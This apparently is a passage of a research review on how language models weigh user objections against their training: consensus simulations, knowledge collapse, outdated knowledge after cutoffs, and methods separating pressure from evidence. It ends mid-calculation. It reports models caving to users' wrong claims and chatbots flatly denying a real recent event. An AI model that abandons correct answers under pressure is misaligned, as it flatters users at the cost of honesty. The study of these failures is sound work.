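### How a community can agree too soon

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, used a simulation to study what happens when scientists learn from each other's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes the 2007 version using an example in which a new drug is slightly better than the old one.

1. Doctors choose between an old drug that they know helps 50% of patients and a new one that they think helps either 51% or 49%. It really helps 51%. (Zollman used an even smaller difference, 50.1% against 50%.)
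2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and prescribes it if that belief is above 0.5.
3. Each doctor treats 1,000 patients and counts the successes.
4. Each doctor updates her belief by Bayes' theorem, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
5. The doctors repeat steps 2 to 4 until either they are all nearly certain that the new drug is better or none of them prescribes it.

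If nobody prescribes the new drug, the mistake is permanent, because results from the old drug reveal nothing about the new one.

Bad luck can produce this outcome even if every doctor reasons correctly. Suppose one doctor gives the new drug to 1,000 patients and 490 recover, a result at least as poor as which occurs about 11% of the time when the drug helps 51%. This result is about 2.2 times as likely if the drug helps 49% as if it helps 51%. A doctor who was 60% sure of the new drug therefore drops to 40% and stops prescribing it. Every colleague who sees the result and was less than 69% sure also stops, unless better results elsewhere outweigh it. If everyone sees everyone's results, one unlucky result can end the testing. If the doctors form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, some are likely to continue, and their later results can correct the error. In Zollman's simulations,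 fully connected communities agreed faster but settled on the worse option more often.

Rosenstock and her co-authors found that this benefit of limited contact is fragile. With six doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring did only about 2 percentage points better when the new drug helped 51% of patients, and practically no better when it helped 53%. They advise against reducing communication but accept as robust Zollman's broader finding that communities do better if different opinions survive for a while. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) repeat Zollman's historical example, the 1954 biopsy study, and suggest that researchers who hadn't heard of it might have kept looking for bacteria.

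*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) shows that stubborn scientists, who start with extreme beliefs, can also keep opinions varied. But when scientists have both extreme beliefs and limited information, they disagree indefinitely and the community never settles on the truth. Stubborn scientists help because some of them keep testing a drug that the others have given up, whereas a single model that defends the same answer in millions of conversations does not test any alternative.

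### False balance

These arguments support having varied inquirers in a community, but they don't justify false balance, in which an informant presents fringe and established views as equals. Du Toit helped geology by working on continental drift, but a 1930 textbook that described the evidence as evenly split would have misinformed its readers.

Kitcher's formula also limits how much effort a weak idea deserves. In the example with 100 chemists, nobody should work on the second method if its chance of success with unlimited effort is below 0.4%. The claim that the Moon landing was staged falls far below any such limit, while the researcher's theory, which has data from several groups, probably doesn't. People need an honest estimate of each method's prospects to apply the formula, and false balance would deprive them of it.

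False balance can also weaken the public's trust in sound findings. *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake* cites studies in which people believed scientific findings less when they thought scientists disagreed. The effect is small, but a model that invented a disagreement would cause it needlessly. Wu and O'Connor also point out that exploring inferior theories uses up effort and delays agreement on better ones. They prefer to have funding bodies coordinate research topics, require companies to share their results, and promote work by scholars whom their fields tend to ignore, none of which requires anyone to misstate the evidence.

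Critics of firmness reasonably reply that researchers use models to decide what to read and try, and can't pursue a theory they have never heard of. In the example, an informant that never mentions the second method leaves all 100 chemists pursuing the first, and the chance of success falls from 83% to 60%. An accurate informant therefore has to name the serious alternatives and report how well the evidence supports each.

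### How one answer can feed back into the text

Suppose people consult many advisers, each wrong on a different 5% of questions. On any question, about 5% of people get a wrong answer, and they can learn the right one from the others. If everyone consults one model that is wrong on 5% of questions, the average error is the same, but on those questions everyone gets the same wrong answer. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that when a few models become the main channel for knowledge, a few institutions, often private ones, gain the authority to decide what circulates.

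The model's answers can then enter the text that trains its successor. Suppose that 90% of the text on some question supports one view, the model always gives that view, and 30% of the new text in each round comes from the model. People write the other 70%. If their writing mirrors the previous round, the view's share $s$ changes by the rule

$$s_{t+1} = 0.3 + 0.7\,s_t.$$

The table compares this with people whose writing continues to support the view 90% of the time.

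| Round | Share if human writing mirrors the previous round | Share if human writing stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | 95.1% | 93% |
| 3 | 96.6% | 93% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 93% |
| Eventually | 100% | 93% |

In the middle column, the minority view loses 30% of its remaining share each round, although nobody has found evidence against it. If each new model gives the view a probability equal to its share of the latest text, the likelihood ratio an objection needs to overturn the majority answer rises from above 9 at first to above about 350 after ten rounds.

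The outcome depends mainly on where people get their views. The right-hand column fits scientists who run their own experiments, and the middle column fits writers who summarise what they find online. The outcome also depends on the model always giving the leading view. If it gave each view in proportion to the text, the leading view's share would stay at 90%. Keeping old text slows the minority view's decline. If each round adds as much text as there was at the start, and people mirror everything written so far, the minority view still has 5.3% after ten rounds, compared with 0.3% when each round replaces the last.

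The model's 30% can include text that people wrote. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that someone may ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write the article herself. An AI-text detector wouldn't flag her article, though its substance came from the model. The same thing happens when writers all rely on Google's top results, but a model makes such articles much easier to produce.

### Simulated collapse

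Peterson uses the term "knowledge collapse" for the progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of the value they see in seeking out more. The Decoder reports his example of a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". The answer leaves out every other explanation, though it isn't invented.

In Peterson's simulation, the truth is a bell-shaped curve with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 learners choose whether to take a sample from the whole curve, take an AI sample that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge, and learners earn more the closer their sample brings it to the truth. They use earlier rounds to estimate what each kind of sample is worth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between public knowledge and the truth after nine generations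 was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as samples from the whole curve, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper.

The size of this effect depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. By default, it omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which is over 40% of the curve. When it omits only what lies beyond two standard deviations, roughly 5%, the effect is minimal. Faster learning about the value of rare knowledge also reduces the harm. Knowledge keeps narrowing only when each new generation takes the existing public knowledge as the full range. Otherwise, the tails still thin, but the problem doesn't keep getting worse.

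Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a different mechanism. In their formal model, people make their own measurements of some quantity and also consult an AI that learns from everyone's beliefs. Neither side allows for the fact that the other's belief already contains its own, so both count the same evidence repeatedly. With $N-1$ people, the group becomes confident in a false value if

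$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ is each person's trust in the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, values just above 0.1 are enough, however many measurements people make. The model leaves out people who check facts or discount the AI because they know that it repeats their own opinions, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge such countervailing forces.

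They also had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people who debated four topics and consulted an authority that summarised their views. In every run, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But this is weak evidence about people, because every participant was the same language model, instructed to consult the authority and update its views.

Shared knowledge could shrink even if models' answers are good. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, and AI advice removes their reason to make the effort. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this result assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge and depends on how readily people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured.

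### What researchers have observed

Wright and colleagues measured how varied models' answers are. They put 200 prompts on each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, and sorted the answers into about 70 million individual claims. Their measure is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the claims that make point $i$. It gives the number of equally common points that would be just as varied. Two equally common points score 2, while a split of 97 to 3 scores only 1.14.

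Newer releases were more varied in every model family except Qwen, which is evidence against the idea that models are steadily narrowing what they offer. But every model scored below a simple web search. GPT-5, the most varied, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results. Giving the models search results raised their scores, and larger models scored lower than smaller ones. False claims also raise the score, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better answers. The study also pooled answers to many prompts, whereas a user normally reads one answer, and it did not measure what anyone came to believe.

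Qiu and colleagues studied a year of ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, about 838,000 from 167,000 users. They measured the variety of concepts in users' own messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates, though for one update the results on the other measures differed. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

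They call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. What people type to a chatbot reflects their tasks as well as their beliefs, and a student who asks for an essay on abortion may hold any view on the subject. A new version of the chatbot may also attract different tasks. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on the programming site Stack Overflow, which fits the theory that people contribute less once AI answers their questions. But people can post less without their views becoming more alike.

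To separate the effect of models from these other causes, Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers could use the same method to vary how firmly the chatbot defends a majority view and compare what users write about the subject months later.

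## Knowledge that has recently changed

A view can also dominate the text because it used to be correct. Pages that were accurate when written usually stay online after the facts change.

### Why old text outnumbers new text

Suppose 10,000 documents give the standard recommendation for treating some disease. A committee then revises it, and by the time a developer collects the training text, 500 documents give the new recommendation, or about 5% of the 10,500 total. A model that matched this split would assign the old recommendation a probability of about 0.95, so a rule that keeps answers with a probability above 0.9 would keep the old recommendation.

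The lag can last for years. The old recommendation stays above 0.9 until about 1,100 documents give the new one, and it keeps its majority until 10,000 do. If people publish 500 documents a year that give the new recommendation and none that repeat the old one, the old one falls below 0.9 after a little over two years and loses its majority after twenty.

A knowledge cutoff can exclude some or all of the 500. If they appeared evenly over the year after the revision, a cutoff three months into that year would leave 125 of them, about 1% of the total, and a cutoff before the revision would leave none. People also keep using a model long after its cutoff. An outdated answer is therefore most probable just after a revision, when a user who objects may well have just read the new guideline.

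The count overstates the problem in one respect. Documents about a revision often state what it replaces and when, so a model can learn from a few of them that the old advice no longer applies. Developers can also give recent text more weight. But neither helps with changes after the training cutoff.

How a model could notice a change depends on what changed. A new event creates a fact that no earlier text could have contained. A revised guideline replaces advice that was once standard, while a retraction withdraws support for a claim without offering a replacement.

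### A president captured overnight

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump announced the operation on social media hours later. WIRED asked several chatbots about the operation the same day. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied "That didn’t happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. Its model had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024.

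Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. CJR calls that answer technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". This seems too generous, since the answer also stated flatly that no such invasion had taken place. Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, writes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake. Marcus, a longtime critic of language models whom WIRED had consulted, blames the models' design, which leaves them stuck at the point where their training ended.

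CJR puts more of the blame on ChatGPT's failure to search the web. Researchers at the Tow Center, which studies digital journalism at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Marcus had already got better answers within hours and suspected that OpenAI had quickly fixed the problem. Both the cutoff and the missing search contributed to the error, because the cutoff made the stored answer wrong and ChatGPT didn't search for the correct one.

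Chatbot companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search. If a system searches less when the model is confident, it will skip the search when an outdated answer has the most support in the training text. Surprising questions can also fail because a system flags them as suspicious. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the system gave the question less computing power and possibly answered it from stale data.

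A model without search can't tell this true report from a hoax. If one user wrote that morning that US forces had captured Maduro, and another that he had resigned and fled to Cuba, both claims would contradict the training text and concern events after it ends, and the model would have no source to check either against. A photograph wouldn't settle the matter. According to EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, viral pictures of the captured president were forgeries, although the capture was real. PolitiFact traced one image to an X user who said he had made it with AI. A model that spotted such a forgery might wrongly conclude that the user had invented the event too.

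Even without search, the model could allow for the time that has passed since its cutoff. Suppose it is 97% sure that someone was president at the cutoff, and 15% of presidents leave office each year (an invented rate). After 16 months, the chance that this person is still president is about $0.97 \times 0.85^{16/12} \approx 0.78$. The odds have dropped from 32 to 1 to less than 4 to 1 before any user objects, so the answer no longer qualifies for protection at a threshold of 0.9. The model should therefore not insist that he is still president, though this doesn't make a capture by foreign troops likely, because most presidents leave office in other ways.

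In the recent-event case, the model needs today's date, its cutoff date and some idea of how quickly such facts change. It can then say that its information ends on a certain date and that it can neither confirm nor rule out the resignation. Suspending judgement in this way about the Moon landings would be a failure, as it was in the conversations Sokol and colleagues collected, because no recent event could change whether people landed there in 1969.

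### Genuine papers judged fake

Models can mistake something unfamiliar for something false even when nobody is arguing with them. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked models to tell genuine references to scientific papers from invented ones, as conferences now do to catch references made up by language models. GPT-5.1, whose knowledge cutoff was September 2024, flagged as invented 41.1% of genuine machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025, including 99.3% of those from 2025.

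GPT-5.1 also caught 95.8% of the invented references in the recent set, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 75.9% of the genuine papers. Its verdict that a recent paper was fake therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which is almost no evidence. The training cutoff explains only part of this, since GPT-5.1 also flagged many genuine papers it could have seen in training. In a smaller test, changing the wording of the prompt shifted the share of genuine papers that a model flagged by 10 to 37 percentage points.

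Newer models from the same company do better but still make many errors. GPT-5.4, which has a cutoff of August 2025, wrongly flagged 56.8% of the papers from 2025. It also wrongly flagged 28.0% of the papers in the recent set from 2024 or earlier, even though these came out before its cutoff.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 7.3% of the recent papers as fake. It caught fewer of the fakes, 71.6%, but its verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 10. It may have seen some of the recent papers in training, so Kim, Brendel and Reizinger also gave models the titles and years of 150 genuine recent papers and asked who wrote them. Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the papers whose authors it could not name. GPT-5.1 could not name any paper's authors and flagged 92% of the papers. Developers can evidently train a model not to treat an unfamiliar paper as fake, though this comparison rests on very few models.

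These models were judging references, and nobody was disputing an answer. But users who correct a model often cite something recent. If the researcher in the minority-theory case cites her group's new paper, a model that behaves like GPT-5.1 will probably treat the citation as a sign that she is making things up.

### Reminding a model of its cutoff

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tried a simple remedy. They added a note to the prompt saying that the training data has a cutoff, and telling the model to answer "uncertain" if a paper could be newer than that or if it couldn't confidently recall the paper. The table shows the results. The share of genuine papers flagged excludes any that the model declined to judge.

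| Model | Genuine recent papers flagged, without → with the reminder | Recent references left undecided, with the reminder | Older references left undecided, without → with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% → 0.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% → 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% → 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% → 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% → 47.0% | 19.2% | 1.2% → 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% → 9.7% | 48.9% | 3.3% → 8.7% |

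The fall to zero for GPT-5.1 does not show that the problem was fully solved, because the model gave a verdict on only about 25 of the 448 recent references, some of which may have been fakes. It also stopped judging half of the older papers, which its training text could have covered. Only Sonnet 4.6 became much more cautious about recent papers while still judging nearly all the older ones.

Admitting uncertainty about a recent paper is still much better than calling it a fake, especially if a person then checks the reference. The drawback is that the models also gave fewer verdicts on older papers. The note's wording may explain some of that drop, because the instruction was to answer "uncertain" whenever the model couldn't recall a paper, whatever its date. The note also didn't give the cutoff date, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of when its training text ended.

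Models are often wrong about their own training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find the dates at which their answers suddenly got worse. Grok-4 reported a cutoff of November 2023 but answered well about events until late 2024. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reported September 2021, but its answers held up until September 2023, and OpenAI gave the cutoff as July 2024. A model that underestimates its cutoff by a year or two will be needlessly unsure about facts it learned well.

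A single cutoff date can also be misleading, because a model can be badly informed about events well before it. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got somewhat worse for events after February 2023 and collapsed only after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that its developer added a limited amount of newer text in later training. The lag may also contribute, because people keep writing about an event for years and have had little time to write about the last months before any cutoff.

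Models also differ in how they respond to questions beyond their knowledge. After the last drop in its answers, Sonnet 4 declined 95.1% of the questions, whereas GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32.2% and tried to answer the rest. A developer can state the cutoff and today's date in the prompt, but still has to test whether the model uses them sensibly.

### Superseded medical advice

Revised guidance is harder to notice than a new event, because questions about guidance seem timeless. Someone who asks who governs a country is plainly asking about today, but a nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a drug may not realise that the figure changed last spring. In one test by Pęzik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B's answer about lead levels in factory workers' blood used older, less protective US thresholds, with no sign of doubt and no mention of the stricter limit the European Union had set in February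 2024. The model's training data probably ended in October 2023.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, measured how often models give outdated advice. They compared successive editions of clinical guidelines and turned 721 differences into multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations found in neither edition, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.69% of the time, the outdated one 15.05%, and one of the other two wrong recommendations 2.87%. When GPT-5 gave a wrong recommendation, it was therefore the outdated one in 84% of cases, whereas random guessing among the three wrong recommendations would produce 33%.

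This is good evidence that outdated knowledge causes many of the model's errors on revised guidance. It is also evidence against the simple document count, because GPT-5 chose the current recommendation nearly five times as often as the old one. When a question named the earlier edition and its year, the models were only 25 to 54% as accurate as they were on the current edition. Many of the revisions were years old, so the new advice had had time to spread.

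Accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance is rarer in the training text, as in the example with 10,500 documents. But rarity can't explain correct answers about guidelines published after the cutoff. The models may have been trained on reports of the trials behind those guidelines, or guessed from the wording of the options. Guessing seems to play some part, since a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters scored 54% and is unlikely to have stored hundreds of guidelines in detail. GPT-5's 71% may therefore overstate its knowledge of the guidelines.

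The models also had trouble linking advice to dates. Guan and colleagues asked them whether a recommendation was current in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at about the right year for only 3.6% of the revisions, and for 78% its answers followed no consistent pattern. The test is strict, because a few stray answers can break a pattern across 27 years. Still, a model that can't date its advice is poorly equipped to detect when that advice is out of date. Search tools changed GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by between −3.2 and +5.6 points. In one failure, the model had found the right guideline along with conflicting documents.

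Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested whether models can use a revision when they are given it. For each of 1,709 real revisions, they gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. They then checked whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had changed.

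| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and found that 144 left out part of a revision. An incomplete answer can still be safe, but 61 of these were clinically wrong. A model could tell the pharmacist that she is right about the new dose but not say which patients it applies to.

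However, only a minority of these failures came from keeping outdated content, which appeared in 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers. Instructing the model to put the new evidence first cut this to 4.3% and made slightly more answers clinically correct, but had no clear effect on how many included the whole change. Outdated content was more common when a revision altered the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) than when it added a new one (3.0%), which is unsurprising because an addition often leaves little old advice to repeat. GPT-5 extracted the revisions and graded the answers, so its errors may have affected the figures, though results from a second model and the clinicians showed a similar gap between recognising a change and including all of it.

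To recognise revised guidance, a model needs to know who issued each version and when, which patients it covers, and whether a later version replaces it. A user can often supply all this in one message. The results suggest that current models will usually accept a revision they can read, and a rule of keeping the old answer because it is probable would stop them from using that ability.

### Withdrawn approvals and retracted papers

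Sometimes the only change is that a source is out of date. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose advanced urothelial (urinary tract) cancer has progressed despite chemotherapy and immunotherapy. In 2025 the European Association of Urology stopped recommending sacituzumab govitecan for this cancer after the drug's US approval was withdrawn. A model that learned the earlier guidelines might still recommend the drug and cite evidence that was valid at the time, which makes the mistake harder to detect.

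This case is a problem for anyone who wants the better argument to decide a dispute. The model can cite real studies and explain how the drug works, while the user can say only that the drug is no longer approved. Her message contains less reasoning, but it includes the one fact that matters, which the model could not have worked out by thinking about the drug.

A retracted paper raises a similar difficulty. The paper and everything that cites it may stay in the training text, while the retraction is often a short notice. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a claim, which is odds of 9 to 1, and one trial accounts for a factor of 10 in those odds. If the journal retracts the trial because its data were invented, the odds should fall to 0.9 to 1, or about 47%. If 200 other papers repeat the claim only because they trusted the trial, they should no longer count as support either. But a model that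 based its confidence on the number of documents would barely change it, because 200 of the 201 papers would not have been retracted.

The retraction doesn't show that the claim is false, and a user who says so has gone too far. The right response is to return to whatever the remaining evidence supports. For this a model needs an up-to-date record of retractions and some way to trace which of its claims depend on each paper. It also needs the reason for the retraction, since a journal may withdraw a paper over a dispute about authorship that leaves the data untouched. (A withdrawn approval calls for the same care, because the original studies may still be sound.)

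### When popular facts are the fragile ones

Developers can also train a model further on new facts. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 2 to 31 billion parameters on deliberately false updates, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They then asked about related facts that the model had answered correctly before, up to five links away in a network of 432,562 facts. In all four models, answers about popular facts changed from right to wrong more often than answers about unpopular ones, even though popular facts might be expected to be the hardest to dislodge because frequent statements get high probabilities.

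After the updates, 21% of the correct answers across all the related facts tested became wrong in Gemma-4-31B and 52% in Qwen3.5-9B. Updates to popular facts also tended to do more harm to other facts, though less consistently. Similar-looking names explained very little of this. The harm was smaller when Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to keep its original answers to some popular questions. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-9B, this lowered the average share of answers about related facts that became wrong from 79.8% to 68.0%. Using unpopular questions instead lowered it to 71.6%.

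A fact is "popular" here if many facts in the network share its answer. The country in which a small company has its headquarters is a popular fact if the answer is the United States, even if few people have written about the company. The measure was only moderately correlated with how often Wikipedia mentions the answer (0.41). Some of the model's correct answers may also have been lucky guesses. A model that names the United States whenever it is unsure will often be right about companies, and a little extra training could easily change such a guess. So the study doesn't show that heavily documented facts, such as the Moon landings, are fragile.

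It also tested changes to a model's parameters, which a user's objection does not alter. A popular answer might therefore withstand objections in conversation but still break when the developer retrains the model. False updates may do more damage than true ones, because Lyon as the capital conflicts with much else that the model has learned about France, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two. Even so, a developer who corrects an outdated answer by changing parameters should recheck the model's accuracy and calibration on related questions. Otherwise, a threshold set before the update could protect errors that the update introduced.

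## Rules that respond to evidence and not to pressure

A threshold of 0.9 treats all four exchanges alike because it does not depend on what the user said. Researchers have proposed rules that use what the user said or information from outside the conversation. None of the experiments below tested the four cases, so how each rule would handle them is an inference.

### Separating pressure from evidence

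*ClashEval* chooses between two finished answers by comparing their probabilities. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* changes the model's attention while the model is producing its answer. Attention is the set of weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one.

1. A program asks the model to quote the parts of the prompt that only press for an answer and the parts that supply relevant information.
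2. The program finds the tokens of those quotations in the original prompt.
3. The model answers the original prompt while the program lowers the attention on the pressing tokens and raises it on the informative ones.

Suppose the pressing words get 20% of the attention at some step and a supplied passage gets 30%. With the settings for Qwen3.5-9B, the program multiplies the weight of the pressing words by 0.3, then raises the passage's share by up to 50 percentage points, to at most 70%. The passage ends up with 70% of the attention and the pressing words with about 3%. (Some of the model's layers don't use this kind of attention and need a different adjustment with the same aim.)

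The researchers tested the method on 300 questions, writing six versions of each. The first is the question alone. In the next two, a user insists on an answer, which is right in one version and wrong in the other. Two more add a passage that supports either the right answer or a false one. In the last, a user insists on one wrong answer while a passage supports a different one, so the researchers can tell from the reply whether the model followed the user, followed the passage or kept its original answer.

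The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on the 182 questions that it answered correctly when nobody tried to influence it.

| Method | Followed the user's wrong claim | Followed the conflicting passage | Accuracy when the user backed the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 50.5% | 97.3% |
| Filtering the prompt before answering | 9.3% | 31.3% | 92.9% |
| Strengthening the effect of the whole context | 42.6% | 53.8% | 96.2% |
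| Steering attention on random tokens | 30.2% | 42.0% | 99.5% |
| Steering attention on the quoted tokens | 6.0% | 60.2% | 97.8% |

Filtering made the model more resistant to users, but it also made the model use the passage much less. Strengthening the context had the opposite problem. Steering attention on the quoted tokens improved both resistance and use of the passage. Steering on random tokens did poorly, which suggests that the gain came from picking the right words. Across five models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, agreement with users' wrong claims was on average 18.8 points lower with this method than with the best existing one.

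Reducing the weight of the user's words worked better than removing it entirely. When the program gave no attention to the words that applied pressure, Qwen3.5-9B followed wrong claims only 1.9% of the time, but its accuracy when the user was right fell to 92.9%. Even a claim made without supporting evidence can contain useful information, and the likelihood ratio allows for this.

A plain instruction also helped. In a two-turn version, where the claim and the passage arrived after the model had answered, the five models followed the passage over the user's claim in 35% of cases on average. An instruction explaining the difference between supplied information and unsupported claims raised this to 51%, and steering attention raised it to 65%. Anyone who can write a prompt can use the instruction, whereas steering requires access to the model's internal calculations.

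These results show that a model can learn to treat two kinds of text differently, but not that doing so makes its answers more accurate. The conflicting passages were deliberately false, and the test included only questions the model had first answered correctly, so every "successful" use of a conflicting passage replaced a true answer with a false one. The test also did not measure whether a model corrects a wrong answer when given a true passage, which is what the pharmacist needs. To measure that, a test would include the questions the model got wrong and supply accurate passages for some and forged ones for others.

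The method should help in the Moon case as long as the user only insists. But if the user pastes in a forged NASA memo, the program would give the memo more attention. In the pharmacist case, much depends on how the model classifies her message, which mixes a title, a contradiction and a reason. The models were less reliable at finding the information in a prompt than at finding the pressure, and they missed more when a prompt contained both. A model that classified her whole message as pressure would discount both her title and her reason.

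Recent events are an even harder case, because "He resigned yesterday" has the form of an unsupported claim but may be the only true information in the conversation. Much of the models' tendency to keep their original answers also remained after steering. When the user and the passage supported different answers, Qwen3.5-9B followed neither in 34% of cases before steering and 36% after.

### Training on both kinds of claim

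Training can teach a model to resist false claims, accept true ones, or both. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared these three kinds of training on equal numbers of harmful and helpful persuasion attempts. Training only for resistance helped against the harmful attempts but destroyed the models' ability to accept correct answers, and training only for acceptance generally did the reverse. Training for both gave the best overall accuracy.

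In the same study, Llama 3.1 70B discussed questions with a much weaker model. Before training, the pair's accuracy depended on which model answered first. One-sided training didn't fix this, while balanced training produced good results in either order. All these models are old now, but the design is still useful because it would show whether a model had merely become impossible to persuade.

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Each question had one version with no added claim and 12 that attributed right or wrong claims to a user, a document or both.

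In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, a correct claim helped more when the prompt attributed it to a document rather than a user. The later training that produces an assistant strengthened this preference. On average, a user's correct claim had 1.19 times the effect of a document's in the original Llama models and 0.85 times in the assistant versions. Favoring documents seems reasonable as a general habit, since published documents have often had some checking. But the "documents" here were only claims labeled as documents, and anyone can paste a paragraph into a chat and label it the same way.

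The preference for documents also makes models easier to mislead. Models kept a right answer 31% of the time when a document made a wrong claim, compared with 41% when a user did. Between 67% and 96% of the models, depending on the question set and the source, accepted most correct claims but gave up most of their right answers when a claim was wrong. When the claims fitted the question's context more naturally, the models relied less on their own knowledge and treated users and documents almost alike, so a false claim that fits the context well might mislead them even if it isn't labelled as a document.

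Li and colleagues then trained two models further, either on the questions alone or on the questions with right and wrong claims from users and documents mixed in. The last column shows the rate of accepting right claims divided by the rate of giving up right answers, which is similar to the ratio of correction to caving in the break-even rule.

| Model and extra training | Kept its right answer against a wrong claim | Accepted a right claim when its own answer was wrong | Ratio |
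|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 18% | 92% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, questions only | 31% | 88% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed claims | 67% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Llama3-8B, none | 25% | 86% | 1.1 |
| Llama3-8B, questions only | 38% | 79% | 1.3 |
| Llama3-8B, mixed claims | 59% | 65% | 1.6 |

They describe the trained models as still very willing to accept corrections, which is generous given that acceptance fell from 92% to 65%. The ratios do show a real improvement, because a model that had only become firmer would give up right and wrong answers less often in the same proportion, without changing its ratio. But a ratio of 2 is low. If a model is right 97% of the time on some type of question, changing its answers raises its accuracy only when the ratio is above 32.

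Whether mixed training is worthwhile again depends on how often users are right. With mixed training, Qwen3-8B kept 36 more of every 100 correct answers when challenged than it did with question-only training, but it accepted 23 fewer of every 100 valid corrections. The gains outweigh the losses if challengers are right in fewer than about 61% of disputes, or 60% for Llama3-8B. Huang's rough estimate for ordinary users was 30%, well below either limit. If a hospital chatbot's users are verified pharmacists, the share could easily be above the limit, and mixed training would then do more harm than good.

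The claims in this experiment came without reasons, so the models could judge them only by rethinking the question. This prepares a model well for the Moon case but less well for the pharmacist's explanation. Training also needs an answer key, and none exists yet for the minority theory. A developer who used the common view as the key would train the model to reject the researcher's view.

As a simpler alternative, Li and colleagues told a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B to rely only on its own knowledge. It kept its right answers against wrong claims 57% of the time, up from 45% without the instruction. Surprisingly, they report that it accepted right claims no less readily. But a model that followed this instruction strictly would be useless in the recent-event case, because its own knowledge cannot include yesterday's news.

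### Looking it up before ruling on it

If a dispute turns on a checkable fact, the model can consult a source before deciding who is right. ChatGPT answered correctly about Venezuela once it searched the web, which shows how much this can help. But searches take time and computing power, and they don't help if the source is less reliable than the model.

A simple calculation makes both limits clear. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the model's probability after it has weighed the objection is $p$, and the source is right with probability $r$, whichever answer is true. If the source contradicts the model, the odds in favour of the model's answer become

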